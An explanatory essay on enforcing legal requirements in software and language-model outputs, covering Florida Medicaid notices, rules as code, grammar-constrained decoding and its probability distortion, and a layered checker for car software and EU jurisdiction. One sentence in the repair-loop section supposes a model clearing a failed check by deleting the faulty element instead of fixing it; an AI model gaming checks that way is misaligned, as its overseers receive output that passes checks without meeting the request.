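# Building legal compliance into generated outputs instead of reviewing them afterwards

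## From a legal text to a constraint on an output

Governments and companies use software to produce many legally regulated documents, including benefit decisions, contracts, trade reports, tax assessments and, increasingly, text from language models. The familiar way to keep these documents lawful is to check them afterwards or wait for a recipient to complain. Another way is to write the legal requirement in a formal language and connect it to the software, so that the software cannot release a document that breaks the requirement. This method suits some requirements better than others, and often suits only part of a single requirement.

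Suppose an agency must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of the decision and state its reasons clearly. A programmer can build in the deadline, because software can compute the last lawful date and send the notice before it. The programmer can also block any notice whose "reasons" field is empty. Clarity is harder to build in. A program can measure sentence length or the share of rare words, but a notice may score well on both and still leave the reader unsure what the agency decided.

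Florida's termination notices for Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, had this problem on a large scale. According to the State of Florida's *Motion to Stay Injunction Pending Appeal* (2026), one computer system determines eligibility and generates the notices, and the state had sent such notices for 35 years. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that they violated the constitutional right to due process. The affected class had 497,918 members as of March 2024, according to the Florida Health Justice Project's *Chianne D. Fact Sheet* (2026). An appeals court upheld the ruling on 4 November 2026. Venkatasubban's *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional* (2026) reported that at times even state employees could not tell whose coverage was ending or why.

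The judge condemned Florida's Medicaid notices and set requirements for new ones. *Case Explainer* (Avery, DeBriere and colleagues, 2026), a guide from an organisation that helped to bring the case, lists what a notice must now contain: the decision, the people it applies to, the household size, the countable income, the eligibility category, any change of category, and the income limit. A programmer can make each of these a compulsory field. But the judge also required the information to be unambiguous, and detailed enough for recipients to assess the decision and choose whether to contest it, which no field can guarantee. Florida had maintained that it could not fix the notices, but *Florida said it couldn't fix confusing Medicaid notices* (Venkatasubban, 2026) reports that the work took only months under the court's order.

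### Rules, standards and open texture

Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix their conditions in advance ("30 days"), from standards, which leave them to judgment in each case ("a reasonable time", "clearly"). Some areas of law consist largely of rules. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) lists tax, family benefits, pensions, monetary penalties and billing contracts, and calls them "algorithms in disguise" because the legal text roughly defines a function from facts to an outcome. Someone with authority can also turn a standard into rules, as the Florida judge did by drawing several rules from the standard of adequate notice.

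Precise-looking words can also need judgment. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated this in 1958 with a bylaw that forbids vehicles in a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but the word alone doesn't settle whether a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car counts, so an official or a judge has to decide. Hart later used the term "open texture" for the way general words leave some unforeseen cases unsettled. Even the computable half of the 30-day duty has this feature. An agency that posts a letter has sent it, but it is unclear whether an agency has sent a notice when it uploads it to an online account the applicant has never opened. Scholars dispute how much of ordinary law is open in this way.

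### Four links between the text and the output

Turning a legal text into a constraint on a finished document takes four steps, any of which can fail even if the other three succeed. The first is to choose an interpretation of the text. The second is to encode that interpretation, which means writing it in a formal language that a computer can execute or check; the resulting program or set of formulas is also called an encoding. The third is to supply the facts of the case, and the fourth is to have software enforce the encoding on the output.

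If a law allows 30 calendar days to send notice of a refusal, the notice for a refusal dated 2 March must leave by 1 April. If the agency's lawyers read "30 days" as working days, notices will go out up to two weeks late, even if the programmer encodes that reading correctly and the software always enforces it. A better programming language does not fix this error of interpretation. Catala, the language that Merigoux and colleagues designed for statutes, stores every duration as a number of days, so its user still has to decide what a phrase such as "two years" means and state that choice explicitly.

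Even if the lawyers read the law correctly, the encoding fails if the programmer writes "one month" where the lawyers meant 30 days. The software then permits a notice on 2 April, a day late. Such errors are hard to see because the program runs normally. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) had the language model GPT-4 translate four English legal statements into a formal logic. Three of the translations ran and looked plausible but encoded the wrong norm. Two of these placed obligations on the wrong people, and in one of them the model had written the correct expectation in the comments beside the faulty code. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the sample is tiny, so the result illustrates the failure but doesn't measure how often current models make it.

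Florida's income test shows how small an omission is enough. In the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026), Judge Marcia Morales Howard reconstructed the calculation from the state's policy manual and from testimony. Let *M* be the monthly countable income of the people who count towards an applicant's household, *L* the income standard for that household size and category, *D* a "standard disregard" (zero for children aged 6 to 18), and *F* the federal poverty level for the household, as a monthly figure. The applicant qualifies if *M* − *D* is below *L*. If not, officials subtract a further five per cent of the poverty level and compare again. The two steps collapse into one condition:

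*M* < *L* + *D* + 0.05*F*

A state official who testified could not give the judge a reason why the limit couldn't be stated as that single number. Under another chapter of the manual, however, staff simply compare countable income with the standard, which amounts to *M* < *L*. The judge pointed out that this is inaccurate because it leaves out both disregards. A program based on that chapter alone would run smoothly but cut off eligible people whose income fell between the two limits.

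Errors can also enter through the facts. If a clerk wrongly enters 20 March as the date of the refusal, the software will calculate correctly and still produce the wrong deadline. Avery and colleagues describe the family of Jennifer V., a Florida mother of a one-year-old and six other children, who learned only after she found a lawyer that the state might not have counted everyone in the household. The state then terminated the one-year-old's coverage again because of the same error. Wiles similarly observes that illegal results from tax software, the field's clearest success, come mostly from the way people translate real events into accounting categories and seldom from the arithmetic.

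Finally, enforcement can fail even when every earlier step is correct. The deadline check may run only in the automated mailing system, so it misses letters that some offices print by hand. Or the software may display a warning that staff have learned to dismiss.

### Where enforcement can happen

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Software selects one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. By itself, this loop doesn't guarantee that the result will have a particular form, so a model that nearly always includes the income limit in a notice can still omit it one time in a thousand.

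Constrained decoding intervenes during generation. Before the model chooses each token, the software blocks any that would break a formal pattern. The pattern may come from a grammar, a finite set of rules that defines which strings are well formed, or from a schema, a formal description of the fields a document must contain and the values each may take. With a suitable schema for the Florida notice, the model could not finish the document without an income limit, and could enter only a number there. Every completed document is guaranteed to match the pattern, but if the pattern allows any number, the income limit may still be wrong.

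With check and repair, the software lets the model finish a draft, tests it against an encoding, and has the model generate another if the draft fails. This suits conditions that connect distant parts of a document or depend on information outside it. For example, the stated income must exceed the stated limit, and the stated household size must match the case file. For more intricate conditions, the test may use a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. The software can guarantee that every notice it sends has passed the test only if it withholds the notice when no draft passes. A person then has to write one, perhaps with little of the 30 days left.

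In post-hoc review, a person or another model examines the finished output without a formal encoding. It is the only one of the three methods that can directly assess whether the reasons are clear, but reviewers miss problems, disagree with each other and find errors late. In Florida, the court's review came through a lawsuit, and by the state's own account the order came seventeen months after a six-day trial. An agency can combine all three methods by using a schema for the fields, a check against the case file, and a reader to judge the meaning.

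### Passing the checks and being right

An output satisfies its constraints when it passes every encoded check. It is legally correct when it is what the law requires, according to an expert, a court or an independent record. The encoding cannot be the standard for legal correctness, because any mistake in it would then count as the law.

Kimber Taylor and her newborn son remained eligible for Medicaid whatever their income, because federal protections cover children and women after childbirth for a continuous period. The state sent her a termination notice that gave no reason. A schema with required fields would have blocked that notice. But a replacement with the right household size, income and limit, and a correct subtraction, would pass every check on the income test and still be unlawful, because her income should not have mattered. A schema can also reject a lawful notice, such as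 one that gives the household size as "three" when the schema accepts only digits.

A reported success rate can measure constraint satisfaction without measuring legal correctness. A system with constrained decoding can satisfy 100 per cent of its constraints by construction, even if the interpretation of the law or the facts are wrong. Checking legal correctness requires someone to examine cases independently, and few organisations do so at scale. Florida redetermined the eligibility of over four million people in the year from April 2023. At trial, according to Avery and colleagues, the state argued that the wrongful terminations before the court were only four cases out of four million. But four was the number of errors examined at trial, which is a poor estimate of how many occurred. The judge, having heard how officials made the decisions, was not persuaded and found a significant risk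 of error throughout the process.

### From logic programs to rules as code

The idea of executing a statute as a program is much older than language models. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the translation of a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into an extended form of the logic behind Prolog, a programming language whose statements are logical rules. In outline, the Act's first clause became a rule that *x* is a British citizen if *x* was born in the United Kingdom on date *y*, *y* is on or after the day the Act took effect, and *x* had a parent who was a citizen or settled in the country on date *y*. To determine whether Peter is a citizen, the program starts from the conclusion that he is, works backwards to the conditions for it, and prompts the user for any missing facts, such as his date of birth. Fariba Sadri,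 then a student, encoded about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. The full program contained roughly 500 rules.

The Act also contains standards, which the group did not try to compute. They left phrases such as "good character" as undefined conditions, so that the program could return a qualified answer such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." Where the Secretary of State had discretion to relax a time limit, they wrote a second rule with the minister's decision as an extra condition. In both cases, a person has to make the judgment and supply it to the program as a fact.

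A provision that looks simple gave the group more trouble. A newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". In Prolog, "not *Q*" holds whenever every attempt to prove *Q* fails. If nobody can identify an infant's parents, the program fails to prove that the infant has a qualifying parent and infers that the infant has none. It then treats the contrary as shown and denies citizenship, which is the opposite of what the Act provides. The group fixed this by defining "has no qualifying parent" to require an identified father and an identified mother, neither of whom qualifies. The presumption now stands if either parent is unknown. The error was entirely in the encoding, since the group had understood the clause correctly from the start and the facts were not in doubt.

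Sergot and colleagues' program answered questions about individuals. They never meant it to be a working system and tried it on only a limited number of cases. The more recent movement known as rules as code has the administrative aim of publishing or maintaining law as an executable program beside the legal text. *Cracking the Code* (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), a working paper for the OECD, traced much of the interest to New Zealand. In 2018 a team of legislative drafters, policy specialists and software developers there spent three weeks trying to encode two statutes, one on rebates of local property taxes and one on holidays. Currently, each company and agency translates the law into its own software, and the translations can diverge. An official coded version, ideally drafted together with the text, would spare them the translation.

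Mohun and Roberts argue that in a digital administration every rule eventually becomes precise instructions, so the government may as well write them itself. That is persuasive for a rebate formula but weaker for laws whose drafters deliberately left room for interpretation, and they accept that imprecision sometimes has value, for example in a law against hate speech. They expected the approach, known as rules as code, to suit prescriptive rules that people apply repeatedly, and they reported scepticism about rules that call for more human judgment. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, finds no settled consensus on what rules as code is or should be. In 2020 Mohun and Roberts knew of no government that had adopted it on a large scale, and they left open what legal status a coded version would have and how anyone would find and correct its errors.

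## Grammars that block invalid text as a model writes

Mohun and Roberts hoped that governments would issue rules in a form that software can run. Regulation B, which implements a US law against discrimination in lending, governs the notice a lender sends when it refuses credit. Its official text already includes sample notices with a checklist of reasons, which a programmer can convert into such a form with little effort. A lender could have a language model fill in one of these notices and use constrained decoding to block every token that departs from the sample.

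A lender has 30 days to notify the applicant once it has all the information it normally considers, according to *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's commentary on the regulation. A refusal must be in writing. It must include the action taken, the lender's name and address, the law's ban on discrimination, the name and address of the supervising agency, and either the specific reasons or an offer to supply them on request, according to the wording quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* The reasons must be the principal ones. A lender can't simply cite its internal policies or a failed credit score, according to another provision quoted in BankersOnline's *reg b adverse action*.

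Sample form C-1, in CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, lists 23 reasons for denying credit, from "Credit application incomplete" to "Value or type of collateral not sufficient", followed by a line for "Other, specify". A programmer could write a grammar that accepts the form's fixed wording, its blanks, and between one and four of the 23 reasons. The limit of four would depart from the law. The CFPB commentary calls more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant but sets no maximum, and a lender that uses a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason. If an applicant were denied for five principal reasons, a decoder that enforced this grammar correctly would still produce an unlawful notice.

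### Masking one token at a time

Suppose the model has reached the heading for the principal reasons. The decoder, the software that selects each token, tracks the position in the grammar, where the opening is complete and a reason must come next. It then finds every token in the model's vocabulary that could still lead to a complete, valid notice. "Length" passes because "Length of employment" and "Length of residence" are both on the list. "Low" fails because no listed reason begins that way, even though "Low income" is good English.

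The decoder masks the failing tokens by setting their probabilities to zero. It then renormalises the remaining probabilities, dividing each by their sum so that they add up to one. If the model gave "Low" 0.8, "Income" 0.14 and "Length" 0.06, and the decoder masks "Low", then "Income" now has 0.7 and "Length" 0.3. The decoder draws one token at random in those proportions, appends it, moves to the new position in the grammar and starts again. It permits the token that ends the text only when the notice is complete.

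In symbols, let *h* be the text so far, *p*(*v* | *h*) the model's probability for the next token *v*, and *A*(*h*) the set of permitted tokens. The allowed mass *α*(*h*) is the sum of the model's probabilities over *A*(*h*). The decoder samples from

*q*(*v* | *h*) = *p*(*v* | *h*) / *α*(*h*) if *v* is in *A*(*h*), and 0 otherwise.

The model itself stays as it was. (Some techniques for limiting copied text or marking text as machine-made also act on these probabilities, but they do not enforce a grammar.)

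*Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu et al., 2027) defines two properties such a decoder should have. It is sound if the text can still be completed validly after any token it permits, and complete if it permits every such token. An unsound decoder can leave a notice with no valid continuation or stop it halfway. An incomplete one may block the word "Bankruptcy" even though the grammar contains it. Incompleteness is harder to spot because every notice the decoder produces still looks normal.

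### What a grammar can describe

The simplest grammars are regular. A finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory, can recognise any text that a regular grammar describes. A regular grammar can describe Form C-1 if the form's fields come in a fixed order. Software can work out in advance which tokens each state permits, then look them up while the model writes.

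Context-free grammars can also describe nesting of any depth, such as brackets inside brackets. To follow one, the decoder needs a pushdown automaton, which is a finite-state automaton with a stack. Each opening bracket puts a marker on top of the stack, and each closing bracket takes one off. JSON, a data format in which objects can contain other objects, needs a stack in its general form. A schema for a particular notice often limits the nesting enough for a finite-state automaton to work.

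Even context-free grammars are poorly suited to comparing values. Form C-1 has blanks for the applicant's credit score and for the lowest and highest possible scores, and the applicant's score should fall between the other two. A programmer could enforce this for three-digit scores by listing every acceptable combination, but the grammar would be enormous. No context-free grammar can express the condition for numbers of unlimited length.

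In practice, a grammar's symbols do not match a model's tokens one to one. A model may produce "Insufficient" as one token or as two. A single token may also finish one symbol and begin another, as when it contains a closing brace followed by a closing bracket. Decoders for context-free grammars therefore usually use a lexer to group characters into symbols, such as numbers or quoted strings, and then a parser to check the order of the symbols.

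Bhat and colleagues illustrate this with sums in brackets. After "1", another digit could continue the number, or a "+" could end it. A ")" would also end the number, but the decoder must block it because no bracket is open. After "(1", the decoder allows ")". Running the lexer and parser afresh on tens of thousands of tokens would take seconds at every step, so GreatGramma, the algorithm these researchers examined, does most of the computation in advance. For each lexer state and token, it computes which sequences of symbols could come out next. It then sorts these sequences into those the parser accepts with any stack, those it rejects with any stack, and those for which the result depends on the stack. Only the last group needs checking while the model writes.

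Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) handle the mismatch differently in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*. Their parser supplies a new pattern for each short stretch of a program. If a token runs past the end of a pattern, the software removes the token and requires the next one to start with the part that matched. This procedure, called token healing, lets the model choose a token that spans the boundary.

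### A proof and the bugs around it

These optimisations are easy to get wrong. According to Bhat and colleagues, GreatGramma's designers found that some earlier decoders let invalid text through, others masked tokens they should have permitted, and others never finished their preparation even for simple grammars. XGrammar, a widely used decoder, failed to compile one of the test grammars and got stuck in loops or crashed on others.

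GreatGramma also had a bug that let its lexer accept the end of the text in the middle of a symbol. For example, if a symbol consists of any number of repetitions of "ab" followed by a final "a", the lexer returns to its starting state after reading "ab". The published design always allowed the text to end in that state so that it could handle empty input, so it accepted "ab" even though the final "a" was missing. Bhat and colleagues found the error while trying to prove the lexer correct, and fixed it by adding a separate starting state that the lexer never re-enters in the middle of a symbol.

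Their proof for the corrected algorithm appeared in November 2026, ahead of a conference in January 2027. They wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It shows that, after any text that can still be completed into valid text, the decoder allows exactly the tokens that keep a valid completion possible, and lets the text end exactly when it is valid. To their knowledge, it is the first such proof to cover a whole decoding algorithm for language models.

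The proof's most restrictive condition is that some whitespace character must end any symbol and otherwise make no difference to the parser. Python and YAML may not satisfy this because their indentation carries meaning. A credit notice probably could if its grammar used line breaks to end symbols, as the paper's JSON example does, because the listed reasons contain spaces but no line breaks. The theorem also takes the lexer and parser as given, so if the programmer left "Bankruptcy" out of the grammar, the decoder would be guaranteed never to print it.

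### Running out of tokens

Even when a notice can still be completed validly, the model may run out of tokens before finishing it. Software normally sets a maximum number of tokens, and a model can use them all on text that is valid so far, for example by opening nested objects and never closing them. In *Stay Within Your Bounds*, Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) add to the usual mask an estimate, for each position in the grammar, of how many tokens it would take to reach a valid ending. Their software discards any token that would leave too few to reach one. It also keeps several candidate texts at once, a method called beam search, and favours tokens that bring the ending closer.

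They tested the method on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, with an allowance of 120 tokens. The tasks were 100 JSON objects, 1,034 database queries and 6,185 formulas that specify goals for drones. Every output from the new decoder was well formed. On the JSON task, Llama-3.1-8B's output was well formed 63.7 per cent of the time without constraints, and between 88 and 96 per cent of the time with four existing masking systems. The new method took about 4 seconds per object, against 1.6 for the fastest of those systems, and the database grammar needed a one-time preparation of 3 hours and 40 minutes. Raising the allowance to 4,096 tokens for the older decoders barely increased the share of JSON objects that matched their schemas.

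In the same experiments, grammatical output was often wrong. With Llama-3.1-8B, all the database queries were grammatical, but only 61.1 per cent returned the right result. The drone formulas were correct 29.6 per cent of the time, so most of the grammatical ones still had the wrong meaning. The unconstrained model did worse on both tasks, at 53.8 and 22.1 per cent, so the constraint did no harm here.

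### How a mask can choose the wrong reason

Masking can also introduce errors. Suppose the lender refused a loan because the applicant's income was too low. The model begins the reason with "Insufficient" with probability 0.9, and writes "Temporary or irregular employment" with probability 0.1. After "Insufficient", it gives nearly all its probability to "income". But the form words that reason as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The only listed reason that starts with "Insufficient" is "Insufficient number of credit references provided", and the model gives that continuation a probability of 0.01.

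Both openings can lead to valid text, so the mask removes neither at the first word, and the decoder chooses "Insufficient" 90 per cent of the time. After that word, the mask removes continuations that held 99 per cent of the probability, and renormalisation raises the remaining 1 per cent to 100 per cent. As a result, 90 per cent of notices state that the applicant supplied too few credit references.

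Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give the general formula. If *p*(*y*) is the probability that the unconstrained model writes a valid text *y*, the masked decoder writes it with probability

*q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) / (*α*₁ × *α*₂ × … × *α*ₙ),

where the *α*s are the allowed masses at each step on the way to *y*. Treating each continuation as a single step, the model writes the reason about credit references with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The allowed masses are 1 and 0.01, so the decoder writes it with probability 0.009 / 0.01 = 0.9. For temporary employment, every allowed mass is 1 and the probability stays at 0.1.

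Conditioning the model on validity gives a very different result. It keeps only the valid texts and scales their probabilities by the same factor, which is equivalent to letting the model write freely and discarding every invalid draft. The valid texts have a total probability of 0.009 + 0.1 = 0.109, so credit references get 0.009 / 0.109, or 8.3 per cent, and temporary employment gets 91.7 per cent. Masking differs because it divides each text's probability by that text's own product of allowed masses, so a text gains most when the model was least likely to continue in a permitted way. Reddy and colleagues measure the distortion at each step as log(1/*α*). It is zero when the model was certain to choose a permitted token, and about 4.6 at the step where the allowed mass is 0.01.

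The notice is well formed but probably gives the wrong reason. The law requires reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and the CFPB warns that ticking the closest item on the form is not enough. A lender that looks only at bank references has to write "insufficient bank references", even though the form offers a similar item about credit references. The masked decoder in the example picks whichever item shares a first word with the sentence the model would have written, rather than the closest item.

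Conditioning on validity also gives the wrong reason, since the applicant's problem was income, not temporary work. It preserves the model's relative probabilities for the strings the grammar allows, but the model had put most of its probability on a phrase the grammar excluded. The regulation lets lenders adapt the list, so the lender could add "Insufficient income" to the grammar, but a programmer would have to foresee every such phrase. Allowing free text after "Other, specify" would remove that need, but it would also remove the guarantee that the text is valid, because the model could then write that the applicant failed to meet internal standards, which the regulation doesn't accept as a reason.

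### Correcting the distortion

The most direct correction is to let the model write drafts without the grammar and discard the invalid ones. In the credit example, this would take about nine drafts for each valid one. Other tasks can take far more. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B wrote 500 draft test files for a database program, and only 2 fitted the grammar.

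Grammar-aligned decoding, which Kanghee Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to reach the same distribution with less waste. For every permitted token, it estimates the chance that the model, continuing without constraints, would finish with a valid text. It multiplies the token's probability by that chance before renormalising. With exact estimates, this gives the correct distribution in the credit example. "Insufficient" gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 and temporary employment 0.1 × 1, which renormalise to 8.3 and 91.7 per cent. But the software has to learn the estimates by sampling, starting too high and lowering them as it finds invalid continuations. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report that this can take thousands of samples. On their database task, the distribution after 100 samples was further from the target than the one plain masking produced.

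Their own method starts with a masked draft and has the model rewrite everything after a random point, still under the mask. The software then decides at random whether to keep the new version, with odds that favour texts to which the unconstrained model gives a high probability and that correct for how often the mask proposes them. Every version is valid, and the distribution moves steadily towards true conditioning. The speed depends on the case. If the software rewrote the whole reason each time, the model in the credit example would still give missing references as the reason 34 per cent of the time after ten rounds and 16 per cent after twenty.

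Draft-conditioned decoding probably suits the notice better. The model first writes an unconstrained draft, then writes the final text under the mask with the draft in its context. If the draft explains that income was too low for the loan, "Income" becomes a likely first word and the mask has less to remove. Reddy and colleagues tested this on four sets of mathematics and logic problems with six models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, counting an answer only if it was both correct and valid. Average accuracy rose from 32.9 per cent with plain masking to 43.5 per cent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 15.2 to 39.0 per cent for the smallest model and from 86.4 to 95.2 per cent for the largest.

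Reddy and colleagues also tried to isolate the mask's effect on accuracy. On a set of harder problems, the largest model answered 76.0 per cent correctly with an ordinary prompt, 70.8 per cent when the prompt described the required format, and 47.6 per cent when the mask enforced it. Having the model write a draft first raised this only to 58.6 per cent. They attribute the fall to renormalisation, but there may also be a simpler cause. A schema with a single field for the answer, like the one in their illustration, leaves the model no space to work the problem out. A draft restores that space, so the improvement from drafting doesn't show how much of the loss came from distorted probabilities.

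Training can reduce the mismatch before any notice is written. In Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues' *GrammarRL* (2026), a model produces several outputs under the mask, and a frozen copy scores them without it. The copy measures how probable each output is given the input, and how probable the input is given the output, which discourages valid but empty answers. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Across three tasks and three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, this improved on plain masking by 9.8 points on average, with no extra computation when the model is in use. But when the 8-billion-parameter model had to pick out names of people and places, training raised its score only from 75.2 to 78.7, while beam search with the untrained model reached 85.7. Training also has to start again whenever the grammar changes, which would be a nuisance for a lender that revises its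 list of reasons.

All these experiments used models that are small by 2026 standards, and none involved legal documents. The mask would degrade the output of a stronger model less if that model already followed the required format, because nearly all its probability would be on tokens the mask allows. The wording of the form and the instructions the model received about it would still matter.

### Constraining meaning before the text is finished

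A mask can enforce more than spelling and punctuation if the software can determine what an unfinished text could still mean. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request for a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. After "1+2", the decoder must block another "+", because that would make the even number 2 part of the sum. But it can allow another "2", because the number could still become 221. The system represents all possible completions of a text as a finite structure with loops, removes those that break the condition, and checks whether any remain.

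The same approach can keep a model from writing code with type errors, such as passing text to a function that expects a number. A checker for finished programs would be too strict, because it might reject "1 + myString" although the model could go on to write "1 + myString.length", which adds two numbers. Nagy and colleagues ran 72 programming tasks in TypeScript at five levels of randomness, for 360 attempts per model. CodeLlama-13B produced code that compiled in 259 attempts without constraints and 319 with ChopChop. A specialised decoder for types, published by Mündler and colleagues in 2025, covers more of the language and reached 347. An attempt counted as a success if the code compiled, whether or not it did the task.

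A grammar alone was a weak safeguard in these tests. One model, asked for a program in a small invented language, began an English sentence with "Here is an equivalent refactored version", and the grammar accepted the words as a series of function calls. In another failure, the model declared a value constant and tried to change it a few lines later. ChopChop would block the change but not the mistaken declaration, because a valid program could still have followed it. By then, a model often cannot recover and fills the rest of the program with blank space, comments or pointless arithmetic.

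Li and colleagues build facts from earlier in the text into the grammar as they go. When a program in their simplified language calls for a piece of text, the grammar at that point lists the variables that contain text. A lender could similarly use facts from outside the notice, generating a separate grammar for each applicant that contains only the reasons in that applicant's decision record. The mask would then rule out the false reason about credit references, though the model would have little left to write. For lenders that use a scoring system, the CFPB commentary describes ways to compute the reasons, such as finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Where a loan officer made the decision, the reasons must come from what that officer reviewed, so the grammar can be no better than the officer's notes.

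This method is hard to apply to free text. A mask that permits every token from which a correct notice could still follow would block almost nothing until the end, because some continuation could nearly always make the notice acceptable. For example, if the sentence "We refused your application because of a bankruptcy" is false, the next sentence could still explain that an earlier letter had said so by mistake.

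Deciding whether an unfinished text has any acceptable completion means searching through infinitely many possible completions. Nagy and colleagues point out that no algorithm can do this for every property, even among properties that a program can readily check on a finished text. Their system therefore uses an approximation, which may allow some unfinished texts that have no acceptable completion, and tests the complete output before returning it. Other tests, such as running a query to see what it returns, can only be done on a complete document.

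Like any system that withholds failed drafts, ChopChop may return nothing. In the experiments, an attempt ended without a result if the model did not produce an acceptable program within 150 seconds.

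## A generator for court jurisdiction and car software

Ma, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints*, describe a system that combines masking with checks on the finished document. They tried it on configuration files for car software and on decisions about which country's courts may hear a dispute. Earlier versions of the paper called the system PRISM and then ATLAS. The latest version uses neither name and reports new experiments.

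The car industry already has a formal description of a valid file, but the EU's rules on jurisdiction are written in ordinary legal prose, so someone has to encode them before software can enforce them.

### Two layers and a repair loop

The system starts from a metamodel, a formal description of the objects a file may contain, their properties and how they may refer to each other. For cars, the industry standard AUTOSAR supplies one. A language model extracts constraints from the standard's written specification and records the objects each one covers, its conditions and exceptions, and the passage it came from. Software links these records to the metamodel, and people settle the links it can't resolve. The latest version produced 1,085 constraints for car software. People also wrote the checking programs, with a model's help, and decided how to interpret the specification.

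Suppose an engineer asks for a timing event that runs an existing piece of software, R, every 10 milliseconds. The first layer constrains the model's output during decoding, using a schema the system builds for this task. The event must have a name, its reference must point to R, and its period must be 10 milliseconds. An ordinary program then converts the output into the industry's file format.

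The second layer checks whether the parts of the finished file are in the right order and whether each reference leads to something that exists. A final check compares the file with the engineer's request rather than with the model's own plan, because if the plan contained 20 milliseconds by mistake, a file that matched it would also be wrong.

If a check fails, the software reports to the model which rule failed and where. The model proposes a change from a list of permitted edits, and the software applies it and runs the checks again, including the comparison with the request. Without that comparison, the model could clear the failure by deleting a faulty timing event instead of correcting it. After a set number of attempts, the system passes the file and the diagnostics to a person. The system also keeps an evidence record that traces each restriction to its source and shows where the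 system enforced it and whether the result passed.

Repair is harder when rules interact. In a test on models of railway networks, 23 of 72 first drafts met every requirement. This rose to 29 when the AI model reviewed its own work, and to 51 when it received the checker's diagnostics and the software blocked harmful changes. Of the 21 runs that still failed, 20 broke the same rule about signals between neighbouring routes. In 16 of those, the software had blocked a repair that would have broken something that already worked.

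### Valid files that did not fit together

The PRISM version of the paper reports that in larger car-software systems, some references pointed to things that did not exist in the other files, even with the schema enforced. The model wrote one component at a time without access to the whole system, and a stronger model did not solve the problem.

*Harness as an Asset* (2026), a paper on a related framework, summarises ATLAS by citing its 100 per cent schema validity, compared with 0 per cent for unconstrained prompting. That figure measures only whether each file has the correct form, not whether the files fit together. The system also combined the mask with several later checks, so the figure does not show how much the mask contributed by itself.

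In the latest version of the paper, Ma and colleagues measure the mask's effect separately. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, 20 car-software tasks with the full schema in the prompt, and ran each task three times. The mask raised the number of outputs with the right structure from 45 of 60 to all 60. Each task gave the same result in all three runs, so the comparison is effectively 15 of 20 tasks against all 20. The mask replaced the model's top-ranked token at fewer than 1% of steps, which was enough to correct the structure in the other five tasks.

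The latest version also reports 60 complete runs with a larger model, producing 255 files that all passed the schema and every required check. But each run built only a single component with its interfaces, and ordinary programs filled in whatever the request had already fixed. These programs applied 1,734 requirements directly and normalised or recovered parts of the model's output 527 times. Only 24 of the 554 checking rules completed a check on an actual object. The system is evidently reliable for small components with a full specification, but it is still unknown whether it can now keep a large system consistent.

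### A vineyard lease in four stages

The Brussels I bis Regulation determines which EU country's courts may hear a cross-border civil dispute. Under Article 4, a claimant can normally sue in the defendant's home country. Article 7 adds courts for some disputes, such as the court at the place where a party had to perform a contract. Article 24 reserves certain disputes, including most about leases of land, for the courts of one country, whatever the parties have agreed. Article 25 lets parties choose a court, and Article 26 gives a court jurisdiction if the defendant appears before it without contesting its jurisdiction. Article 31 covers some situations in which the same dispute is before several courts.

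Suppose a company in Munich leases a vineyard in Alsace to a wine grower who lives in Milan. In the signed lease, they agree that the Munich courts will hear any dispute. The grower stops paying rent, and the company sues in Munich to end the lease and recover the land.

PRISM would process this case in four stages. First, the model turns the facts into a structured record of the parties, their roles, the contract and the land. The record includes the "connecting factors" that tie the dispute to a country, here the land in France, the grower's home in Italy and the clause naming Munich. Second, the system links the land to Article 24, the clause to Article 25, the grower's home to Article 4 and the place of performance to Article 7.

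Third, the model writes its decision under a schema that enforces a fixed order of priority. It must commit to one basis for jurisdiction before it writes any explanation. The order, from strongest to weakest, is:

1. exclusive jurisdiction (Article 24)
2. an agreement between the parties (Articles 25 and 31)
3. a stay because of parallel proceedings (Article 31 alone)
4. special jurisdiction (Article 7)
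5. general jurisdiction (Article 4) and appearance (Article 26)

Since the record contains land, the schema selects exclusive jurisdiction. Fourth, a program checks the finished draft. If the draft also relies on Article 25, the program finds that Article 24 overrides that article, and the repair step removes the reliance on Article 25. For a contract that did not involve land, the program would also check whether the clause met the formal requirements, and would make the system abstain if the facts did not show that it did.

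The system would then release a decision that the French courts have jurisdiction, together with a register of the provisions, the connecting factors and any missing facts. That decision is correct, because a clause that conflicts with Article 24 has no effect under Article 25. The Munich court would not gain jurisdiction even if the grower defended the case there without objecting, because Article 26 has the same exception.

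But the outcome depends on the first stage. If the model records the lease as an ordinary business contract and omits the land, nothing in the record leads to Article 24. The schema then selects the clause as the strongest basis on record, and the resulting decision, which sends the dispute to Munich, could still pass every check.

### Sixteen wrong answers that passed every rule

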